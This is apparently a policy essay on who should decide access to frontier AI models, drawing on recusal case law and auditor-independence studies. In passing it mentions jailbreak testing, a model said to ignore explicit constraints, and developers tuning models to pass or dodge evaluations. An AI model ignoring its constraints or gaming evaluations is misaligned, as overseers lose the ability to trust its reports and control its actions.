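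The Commerce Department had an interest in the outcome, since its job includes promoting American products. Lutnick said that the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. That is useful, but the test covered only Chinese claims, so it can't show whether American models favour their own government's claims.

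The numbers may still be right. A small bias in the method is unlikely to explain such a large jailbreak gap, and DeepSeek's defenders can download the models and run their own jailbreak tests. Readers have less reason to trust the choice of which risks to measure, because CAISI made that choice alone.

### The case for government control

Only a government can combine a model's test results with secret intelligence about its enemies. Suppose the NSA knows that foreign hackers are preparing to attack a particular type of power-station software, and that a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in that software. Anthropic could not weigh that danger because it wouldn't know about the planned attack. A government can also compare the models of several companies, which would be reluctant to show them to each other.

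A government's other advantage is a democratic mandate. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question officials under oath, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives to decide whether a French bank may use Mythos. Critics of the June ban accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress says the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

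Keeping the NSA's threshold secret also has a reasonable justification. A developer that knew the threshold and the exact test could train a model to score just below it, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry the NSA most.

### Secret thresholds, no appeal and favouritism

Keeping the threshold secret doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, because the government could publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object without revealing anything about the test. The EU's powers to evaluate models are set out in published law. Ropes & Gray warns that under the US system a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and notes that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is covered has a reason to submit every model and to avoid annoying the people who decide.

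The lack of an appeal makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic believed that the government had misunderstood a minor jailbreak, but had to negotiate with the department that had issued the ban. A large company can send executives to Washington for weeks, but a small one might run out of money before the talks end. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 had no part in the talks.

Choosing trusted partners also makes favouritism possible, because security firms left off the list are at a disadvantage, as they were under Project Glasswing. OpenAI had not named its roughly 20 approved customers when O'Brien's report appeared, so outsiders could not check whether the list favoured the administration's friends. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving a new model to one political party before an election and withholding it from the other. There is no evidence that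 this has happened, but under the present rules outsiders probably wouldn't find out if it did.

Large companies may already have an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the August framework, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the government planned to exempt cheaper open models from review. An exemption would spare their developers much of the burden, but they would still have trouble planning a more powerful model without knowing where the exemption ends.

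This secrecy also weakens the argument from democracy, because voters can only punish a bad decision if they hear about it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that the administration was choosing who got access company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Congress had not passed a law setting out how these reviews should work.

Government control also stops at the border. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in performance, according to CNBC. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who had already opposed the May draft of the order, responded that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down. If an attacker could do 80% as much damage with Kimi K3 as with Fable 5, keeping Fable 5 from that attacker would prevent only the other 20%. The hospital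 that lost access to Fable 5 would still lose whatever Fable 5 did better.

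## When should an interested decision-maker step aside?

AI companies and the US government both decide who may use AI models, and both have a stake in those decisions. Under an old legal rule, no one may be the judge in their own case. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied this rule when he ruled for Thomas Bonham, a doctor whom the London College of Physicians had fined and jailed for practising without its licence. The College had accused and tried Bonham, and it stood to keep half the fine.

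Nearly every decision-maker has some stake in the outcome, even if it is only a wish to have been right in an earlier decision. Courts have therefore developed several tests for when a stake is serious enough to require recusal.

### Money, risk and appearance

In the 1920s, some village mayors in Ohio could try people for possessing alcohol. The mayor of North College Hill earned a fee for these cases only when he convicted. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated due process, the Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, because the mayor had a direct and substantial financial interest in convicting. The court allowed an exception for sums too small to matter, but the mayor had collected $696.35 on top of his salary.

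The U.S. Supreme Court went further in Ward v. Monroeville (1972). The fines went to the town and the mayor kept nothing, but he was responsible for the town's finances, so he might still have been tempted to convict.

The judge's stake was harder to measure in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court case. A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company Massey to pay Hugh Caperton and his businesses $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million supporting Brent Benjamin, a candidate for the state's highest court. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined, and Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes. He refused three times to step aside from Massey's appeal, and twice voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict.

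The US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have stepped aside. It asked whether there was a serious risk of actual bias, given how people in his position tend to behave, without trying to find out whether he was actually biased. It compared Blankenship's spending to choosing the judge in one's own case, though nobody alleged that the two men had made a deal.

British courts ask how a decision would look to an outsider. Shirley Porter led Westminster council in London when it sold homes at a discount. An auditor found wilful misconduct and held her liable for the £31 million cost. She argued that he had shown bias by giving a press conference during his investigation. The auditor had refused to step aside when people objected to how he was conducting it, according to the law report *Porter v Magill* (ICLR, 2001).

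Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence* quotes the test Lord Hope set in the case, which was whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" would see a real possibility of bias. Earlier courts had looked for a "real danger" of bias, as Atrill (2003) explains in *Who is the "Fair-Minded and Informed Observer"?* Porter lost because the judges thought such an observer would see the press conference as a mistake rather than a sign of bias.

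This imaginary observer is "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious", according to a later judgment summarised in New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008). That judgment also says a court need not take a judge's own account at face value. The test also covers bias that people don't notice in themselves. A 2003 House of Lords judgment, published by BAILII, a free legal database, concerned a barrister who appeared before lay members of an employment tribunal with whom he had previously sat as a part-time judge. Nobody suggested that the lay members were actually biased, but the House of Lords thought an observer might suspect them of unconsciously favouring a former colleague, and said such appearances should stop.

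### When competitors sit in judgment

In 1965 a professional association asked the Alabama Board of Optometry to revoke the licences of several optometrists because they worked for a company, Lee Optical. Every member of the board belonged to the association, which admitted only independent practitioners. Company employees made up half of the state's optometrists, so the board's members could expect more customers if the board drove those employees out of practice.

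In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that a lower court had good grounds to disqualify Alabama's optometry board. The lower court had asked only whether an average person in the members' place would face a "possible temptation", so the optometrists didn't have to prove that any member had given in to it. But the justices sent the case back for reconsideration because Alabama's highest court had meanwhile ruled that optometrists could work for a corporation.

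This protection applies to decisions about particular people. People who write general rules are allowed to have a stake in them. In *Wall v. American Optometric Association, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia quoted an earlier ruling that the Constitution doesn't require rule-makers to be free of bias, although anyone disciplined under their rules could still object to the tribunal. The U.S. Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), where a Texas optometrist objected to the make-up of his state's board but faced no charge before it. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 were a general rule, whereas a decision on one researcher's application is more like a disciplinary case.

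Hoke (2011), the general counsel of an American engineering society, makes a good argument for letting interested people write rules. In *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*, she defends technical committees whose members work in the industry they write standards for. She considers such a committee ethical if its members' interests are balanced and disclosed, and everyone acts in good faith. Her example of how it can go wrong is the Hydrolevel case.

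### The Hydrolevel case

A boiler can explode if it keeps heating without enough water. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that most US states have made law. In 1971 the code required a device to cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the window that shows the water level.

The leading manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller (M&M), used a float to trigger the cut-off. A newer company, Hydrolevel, used an electrical probe. Boiling water surges and bubbles, and the probe could lose contact while the boiler still had enough water, so Hydrolevel added a delay of 60 to 90 seconds. In early 1971, a major customer decided to switch from M&M to Hydrolevel, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Hydrolevel Corp. v. American Soc. of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981).

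Eugene Mitchell, M&M's head of sales, thought he could protect the business if ASME said the delay broke the code. His colleague John James was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code. That spring, according to Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, the two men discussed the idea over dinner in Chicago with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. Hardin was also an executive at a company that insured boilers.

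James and Hardin drafted a letter to ASME that they believed would get the answer M&M wanted. It asked whether a cut-off could have a time delay that let the water fall below the visible part of the glass, and it did not mention Hydrolevel. Mitchell signed it on 12 April, so neither James's nor Hardin's name was on it.

An ASME official passed the letter to Hardin to answer, not knowing that Hardin had helped write it. Under ASME's procedure, a subcommittee chairman could reply alone if he treated the reply as "unofficial", and nobody reviewed that choice. Hardin's answer, sent on 29 April on ASME letterhead, said that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. The appeals court pointed out that a device placed high enough on the boiler would stop the fuel in time, even with a delay.

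M&M's salesmen used the letter to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code. Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer in early 1972 and asked ASME to correct it. James, who had by then replaced Hardin as chairman, sat out the subcommittee's discussion but afterwards helped draft a critical part of its reply. In June ASME wrote that a delay was acceptable if the fuel still stopped before the water fell too low. According to Hoke, many customers still believed that the device broke the code, and Hydrolevel eventually went bankrupt.

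James's part in the original letter came out at a Senate hearing, and Hydrolevel sued in 1975. M&M and the insurer settled for a total of $800,000. ASME went to trial, arguing that it had gained nothing and that two volunteers had misused its name. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), ASME's lawyer conceded that "the loaded letter got a loaded response". The court held ASME liable, six to three, because the volunteers had acted with the authority ASME appeared to give them. After a second trial over damages, ASME settled for $4.75 million.

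A neutral official at ASME assigned the questions, but he couldn't keep Hardin away from this one because he didn't know Hardin had helped write it. James's recusal also failed, because he left the discussion but then helped write the answer. The same could happen at an AI company if a manager wrote the risk assessment that voters relied on, then stepped aside from the vote on a critic's application.

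ASME later required at least five people to review each interpretation. It also began publishing its answers, told people they could appeal, and made staff and committee members sign a pledge to follow its conflict-of-interest rules.

### Supervising dentists instead of removing them

North Carolina gave official power to a group of competitors by reserving six of the eight seats on the state's dental board for practising dentists. After dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. State law didn't say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry, but the businesses stopped offering the service.

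North Carolina's dental board argued that, as a state agency, it was exempt from competition law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). A board controlled by people who work in the trade it regulates can claim the exemption only if the state actively supervises it. The majority was concerned about the structural risk that the dentists would confuse their own interests with the state's goals, though it did not question their good faith.

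The dentists could stay on the board. This kind of supervision is an alternative to recusal that keeps the experts but gives someone else the final say. The supervisor must not work in the trade, must review the substance of a decision, and must be able to veto or change it. Having the power to review decisions isn't enough if the supervisor never uses it. Non-binding guidance from FTC staff (2015) adds that the review must come before the decision takes effect.

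The guidance also explains how a minority can control a board. If a board has three electricians and four outsiders, and new rules need five votes, the electricians can block any rule. Even without a veto, they may control the board if the outsiders know little about the business and routinely defer to them. Someone who leaves the trade to serve on the board but intends to return still counts as a member of the trade. An AI company could keep control of access decisions in the same way after appointing a panel made up mostly of outsiders, especially if its own staff were the panel's only source of information about the risks.

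*Opinion analysis* (Fraser, 2015) reports that Justice Alito dissented, arguing that dentists had regulated themselves since before the US had a federal competition law and that courts should not judge whether a state agency is independent enough.

### Measuring bias and expertise

The courts relied on common sense about temptation, but researchers have measured how stakes affect experts' decisions. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes cast between 1997 and 2011 by 1,379 outside experts who advised the US drug regulator. Members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were almost five times as high. If a member without ties had a 50% chance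 of voting for the company, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias, which somewhat supports Hoke's idea that opposing interests can balance out. But the study doesn't prove that the ties changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire experts who already think well of their drugs.

Removing people with a stake can also remove the people who know the most. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examined nearly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. It compared permanent and temporary committee members who had cited an applicant's earlier work. Both groups knew the field, but permanent members had more influence. Each additional permanent member from the applicant's field raised the chance of funding by about 2 to 3%, even when the applications were equally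 good.

The committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones in their members' own fields, as measured by later publications and citations. This knowledge slightly outweighed the bias, so excluding these reviewers might have led to worse funding decisions. But these reviewers tended to favour work close to their own, while a developer has reason to reject a critic. A developer's knowledge may be less useful if it mainly helps the developer find plausible reasons to refuse.

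Disclosure seems to be a way to keep the experts while warning everyone else about their stakes. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other students who could study the jars closely. The researchers paid some advisers for accurate estimates and others for high ones.

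Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret, and about $24 when the students they advised knew about it. The students discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough, and their estimates got worse. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or may have expected the students to discount the advice.

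Guessing the value of coins is very different from assessing an AI model, and professionals with reputations to protect may behave better. Disclosure also helps a rejected applicant less than it helps someone receiving advice. A reader can treat a company's safety report with more caution after learning who paid for it, but telling a researcher that the company had a stake in refusing access doesn't give the researcher access.

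### The case against stepping aside

Sometimes nobody without a stake is available. In United States v. Will (1980), federal judges challenged laws that had stopped their pay from rising. Every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, had a financial interest in the outcome. The Supreme Court applied the rule of necessity, which lets an interested judge decide a case if otherwise nobody could. It then ruled partly for the judges and partly against them.

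Anthropic could make a similar argument about Claude Mythos, since it holds the model and knows the most about it. But the federal judges couldn't hand their case to anyone else, while Anthropic could let an outsider decide on an application for access and then carry out the decision. The rule of necessity would excuse the company only if it had looked for a suitable outsider and found none.

Qualified people with no stake in the decision may be hard to find. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies.

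A company could sensibly decide most applications itself and recuse itself only from those made by its critics, which would reduce the need for outsiders. Suppose its staff misjudge 10 out of 100 ordinary applications, while less knowledgeable outsiders misjudge 20, so the staff should decide those. If self-interest leads the staff to misjudge another 25 out of 100 when the applicants are critics, they would get 35 wrong and the outsiders still only 20. The outsiders should then decide the critics' applications.

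People can also demand recusal as a tactic. In his dissent in *Caperton*, Chief Justice Roberts complained that the majority's test for recusal was too vague and listed 40 questions it left open. Justice Scalia predicted that lawyers would use the test tactically. The majority replied that the facts were extreme and that similar cases would be rare.

One judge on the West Virginia court stepped aside after photographs appeared of him on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera. Massey then got another judge to step aside, apparently because that judge had publicly criticised Blankenship's role in the election. Benjamin, who had refused to step aside himself, chose both replacements.

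An AI company could use the same tactic against an evaluator who had criticised it. If past criticism disqualified people but past praise did not, recusal would make evaluations more favourable to the company. An interested person who steps aside also should not choose their replacement.

*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) challenges the rule that no one should judge their own case. Vermeule calls the rule a half-truth because constitutions often let institutions decide matters in which they have a stake. The US Congress, for example, sets its members' pay and judges disputes over their elections. Giving these decisions to someone else could weaken Congress's independence. In other cases, applying the rule could sacrifice expertise or make officials less active. Vermeule sees impartiality as one value to be traded off against others.

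Vermeule is right that a stake alone doesn't settle who should decide, and Li's results fit that view. But members of Congress who vote themselves a pay rise have to face the voters, and a constitutional amendment delays the rise until after the next election. A researcher whom Anthropic rejects has no vote on who runs the company. Weighing the trade-offs, as Vermeule recommends, could therefore favour recusal when a critic applies, particularly if an outsider could learn enough about the risks to decide well.

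### Applying the tests to a critic's application

The researcher in the first example wants to check Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos has become less likely to ignore explicit constraints. If Anthropic were a court, whether it should step aside would depend on which recusal test was applied.

| Test | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct financial stake (*Tumey*) | Would the person deciding gain money by refusing? | Probably not much from one refusal, even if they own shares |
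| Serious risk of bias (*Caperton*) | Would an average person in that job be strongly tempted to refuse? | Probably, if they worked on the claim or report to someone who did |
| Appearance of bias (*Porter*) | Would a fair-minded, informed observer see a real possibility of bias? | Yes, unless someone independent had confirmed the reasons |
| Competitor as judge (*Gibson*) | Does the person deciding compete with the applicant? | Not with a university researcher, but yes with another AI company |

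Anthropic could improve matters by giving the decision to a team that had no part in making the claim. That team would have less of its own reputation at stake, though it would still resemble the mayor in Ward, who kept none of the fines but was responsible for his town's finances. An outsider would avoid this problem only if Anthropic didn't choose someone it expected to refuse access. Choosing such a person would be close to what Blankenship did when he helped elect a judge.

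None of these tests legally binds Anthropic. The American constitutional cases limit governments, and the British test governs courts and public bodies. A private company can generally refuse a customer without a fair hearing. The analogy is also imperfect because a convicted defendant loses money or liberty, whereas the researcher loses an opportunity that Anthropic never promised. Wrongly granting access could also harm other people, so the applicant shouldn't automatically get access when the arguments are evenly balanced.

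Competition law applies to companies, but *Hydrolevel* and the dental case both involved competitors acting through a shared body. A developer that turns down a critic on its own is in a much stronger legal position. If AI companies set up a joint committee to decide who could test their models, and the committee shut out a competitor, the two cases would be much more relevant.

Government gatekeepers are closer to the original cases because due process does apply to them. But the applicant would probably have to show that the government was taking away liberty or property. Anthropic could more easily argue this about the June ban, which stopped it from selling two models, than a researcher could about a model they had never been allowed to use.

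A company could still adopt the practical parts of these rules voluntarily. It could require staff to disclose any role in the disputed claim before it assigns the application, and bar anyone with such a role from writing the risk assessment or voting. It could also let an outsider review the substance of a refusal before the refusal takes effect. Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a neutral authority with binding power over disputes about evaluators' access.

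## Do auditors report differently when the audited firm no longer picks and pays them?

Anthropic chose Faculty and pays for its evaluations. In most auditing, the audited firm likewise chooses and pays its auditor. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they knew of no audit market where the audited party didn't hire its own auditor. They created such a market with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, and compared it with the usual arrangement.

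### How Gujarat audited its factories

Gujarat has a large textile industry and three of India's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

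The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, and could lose their certification for a false report. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The board gave them only a cursory review, and factories had gone to court to get rid of them, complaining that the board never followed them up. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Because they were paid so little, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

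### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to submit this type of audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
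| Re-measurement | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. This showed how far auditors misreported under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of ordinary plants as just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it) and 7% as above it. The colleges found 19% just below and 59% above. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges would have found most readings just below the limit too.

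Across all pollutants, auditors of plants under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants it was assigned than at the plants that hired it. An influx of more honest firms into the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

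About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. Part of it came from a few very dirty comparison plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

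The plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, which the board was most likely to punish if auditors reported accurately. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Better audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the board had never punished anyone.

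### Which change mattered most?

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes mattered, because the researchers tested them as one package. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. For example, if a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can choose a lenient one. Randomly assigning auditors won't help if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the samples, and re-measurement is a weak threat if lenient auditors keep getting repeat business.

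Anthropic has said it prefers pooled funding. If the company still chose its evaluator, though, pooled funding would be close to the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues expected not to work.

There is some non-experimental evidence about individual parts of the new rules. Bonuses for accuracy began only in the second year. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses started, with no similar jump at other plants. The bonuses probably made auditors more truthful, unless something else changed for the group under the new rules at the same time.

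Re-measurement may also have made reports more accurate by itself. When the colleges began checking ordinary plants near the end of the second year, audit firms reported more accurately at ordinary plants if a client's plant had recently been checked, perhaps because they realised that a check could now happen there. Recent checks made no such difference at assigned plants, where checking was already routine. Extra income alone doesn't seem to explain the results, since firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra money but still misreported more at ordinary plants.

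The researchers tentatively estimated the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They followed the system for only two years and warned that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Italian mayors lose their choice of auditor

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor, because it didn't change the rules on pay. Professional auditors must review every Italian municipality's budget. Before the reform, the local council, where the mayor always has a majority, appointed them for three years and could renew the appointment once. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this system with a random draw from a list of qualified accountants. The government had a strong interest in stricter audits, since Italian municipalities can't default and their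 deficits count towards the national budget.

Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ran out, between 2012 and 2015, and mayors couldn't change that date. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this staggered timing to compare municipalities that had switched with those that hadn't yet. Its main sample covers 5,603 municipalities.

Drawing auditors at random left them with fewer local ties. Before the reform, nearly a third of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, 57% won a second term, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards each figure was about 1%. Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor improved their budget balance by about €16 per resident, or 8%, and increased their debt repayments by a similar percentage. They did so mostly by collecting over 20% more property tax. Changes in tax rates didn't explain the increase,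 which suggests that municipalities were pursuing owners they had previously left alone.

Vannutelli measured budgets, not whether audit reports were true, so her results don't show directly that the new auditors were more honest. Italian municipal auditors also advise on the budget throughout the year, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. The changes were improvements by the national government's standards, but residents who paid more tax may have disagreed.

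The pattern of results still points to independence as an explanation. The effects were larger where local politicians had probably had more influence over the auditor before the reform, for example because the auditor lived locally. They were also larger when the new auditor lived at least an hour away. But in a later version of the paper, Vannutelli found that the effects also increased with the auditor's expertise, so a reform that replaced experts with independent novices might achieve less.

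The reform also met political resistance. In December 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee, during negotiations with the government over other financial measures.

### When Standard & Poor's changed who paid

Bond ratings provide a test of whether it matters who pays. A bond is a tradable loan, and a rating estimates how likely the borrower is to repay it. The rating agency Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970. Its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging borrowers too.

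*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so a change in the economy or in a borrower's finances should have affected both ratings. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, but the gap disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by an average of a fifth of a rating category, and the borrower's interest rate fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose borrowers had more to gain from a better rating.

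Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, even if this change looks like bias. Sam Bonsall studied the same period in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) and found that agencies paid by borrowers became relatively better at predicting default. He argues that agencies get more private information when they have a contract with the borrower. If he is right, S&P may have been too pessimistic before 1974 because it had less information. Bonsall later worked on another study that defends agencies paid by borrowers, and told Penn State that they act responsibly "because they have a reputation to maintain".

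More recent comparisons don't clearly favour either payment model. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies paid by borrowers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Among the borrower-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, but Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

Investors who pay for ratings can have conflicts of interest too. Regulations can require them to hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so an investor who wants a risky bond for its high return may also want it to have a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher returns. Asking AI customers to pay for evaluations could cause a similar problem. A bank that has rebuilt its software around Claude would want to know about a serious danger,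 but it might also want a report that satisfies its regulator.

### Bias in honest auditors

Some of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their numbers were false, but an auditor can also favour a client while sincerely trying to be fair. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and argues that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

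*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment in which 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm read five cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. No real client was involved, and nobody's pay depended on the answer.

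The effect was modest, and a related difference in how the auditors valued items in the accounts wasn't statistically significant. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Moore and his co-authors then asked members of the public to act as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. Each agent gave a public valuation and then a private one, and earned a bonus if the private one was close to an estimate by impartial experts. If the agents had only been exaggerating for their clients, they should have stopped in private. Their private valuations were still biased, which suggests that the agents believed them.

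Accuracy bonuses seem to have worked better in Gujarat, probably because the auditors there only had to take a measurement and report it. A bonus gives people a reason to stop lying, but it doesn't help them see which of their sincere judgments are wrong. Max Bazerman argued in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, his testimony to the US financial regulator, that deterrence cannot stop unconscious bias and that publicising conflicts of interest probably won't either. The Gujarat results suggest he was too pessimistic about incentives in general, though not necessarily about cases where the right answer is unclear.

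Auditors may favour a client because they have come to see things from the client's side, even if they aren't paid more to do so. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes an experiment by Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio with 144 experienced German auditors, who reviewed accounts that contained errors or doubtful judgments. The more an auditor identified with the client, the smaller the corrections they proposed. Explicit pressure also led to smaller corrections than a hint did. But auditors who felt the pressure was intense enough to threaten their professional independence proposed larger corrections.

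Anthropic could therefore influence an evaluator more by being friendly than by making threats. METR's embedded staff take no pay from the company, but they work alongside its employees. This helps them learn things an outsider would miss. It could also make them more sympathetic to Anthropic's explanations, though nobody has measured whether it does.

### Do rotation and oversight boards help?

Replacing auditors every few years can keep them from growing too close to their clients. Under Gujarat's old system, plants could keep the same auditor for no more than three years, yet 29% of readings were false reports of compliance. The plant also chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work.

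After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly. Duflo and colleagues note that the US didn't adopt the idea. It did introduce time limits on auditors, but Vannutelli cites research that found these had limited benefits because a few large firms dominate the market.

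It is hard to show that a long relationship makes audits worse. Companies usually decide when to change auditors, and one that does so after three years may have fallen out with a strict auditor or may have something to hide. Simply comparing short and long relationships therefore doesn't isolate the effect of time. Italy's reform had more effect where the last auditor chosen under the old system was in a first term, and so could still hope for a second, than where that auditor was already in a second term. This hints that the prospect of reappointment matters. But the reform combined shorter relationships with random selection, so it isn't evidence that rotation alone would help.

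Rotation also has a drawback, since every new auditor has to learn how the client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex fields. A frontier AI company is complex, so an evaluator replaced every year might leave just as it was beginning to understand the company's data.

Another common remedy is a public board that inspects the auditors. The US created one after the Enron accounting scandal, with the power to investigate and fine audit firms. Such a board can become too close to the industry, especially if its staff hope to work there. In 2019 KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, paid a $50 million penalty to the US financial regulator, partly because it had used leaked information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the people involved had left the board to work for KPMG.

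Inspections can also change what auditors pay attention to. Arruñada (2026), in *Observable but not verifiable*, argues that a system based mainly on inspections and legal liability rewards auditors for relying on what they can prove, and tends to discourage them from using what they notice but can't prove. An embedded AI evaluator might sense from conversations that a safety team was being rushed, but leave this out of a report because an inspector would ask for documents to support it.

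Stricter independence may have a similar drawback. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025), a theoretical study, finds that making an auditor more independent or more expert can sometimes reduce communication. Staff at an AI company might likewise stop sharing early doubts with an evaluator they saw as an inspector. These are arguments and models, not measurements, and neither shows that oversight boards do more harm than good.

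### Can AI evaluation copy Gujarat?

Gujarat's system depended on a numerical limit and a repeatable measurement, which AI evaluation often lacks. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could measure them at the same chimney with the same method, usually within a couple of weeks.

Some AI tests can be checked in a similar way. If an evaluator reports that a model complied with 8% of malicious requests, another evaluator can send the same requests to the same version of the model. An unannounced retest on the version that customers use would also catch a developer that had submitted a specially tuned version, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick.

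METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models is much harder to check than a measurement of particles, because the evidence was so ambiguous. If a second team had reached a different figure, nobody could tell which team was wrong. Even a precise figure wouldn't show whether the models were improving too fast, because there is no legal limit to compare it with, as there is for particles.

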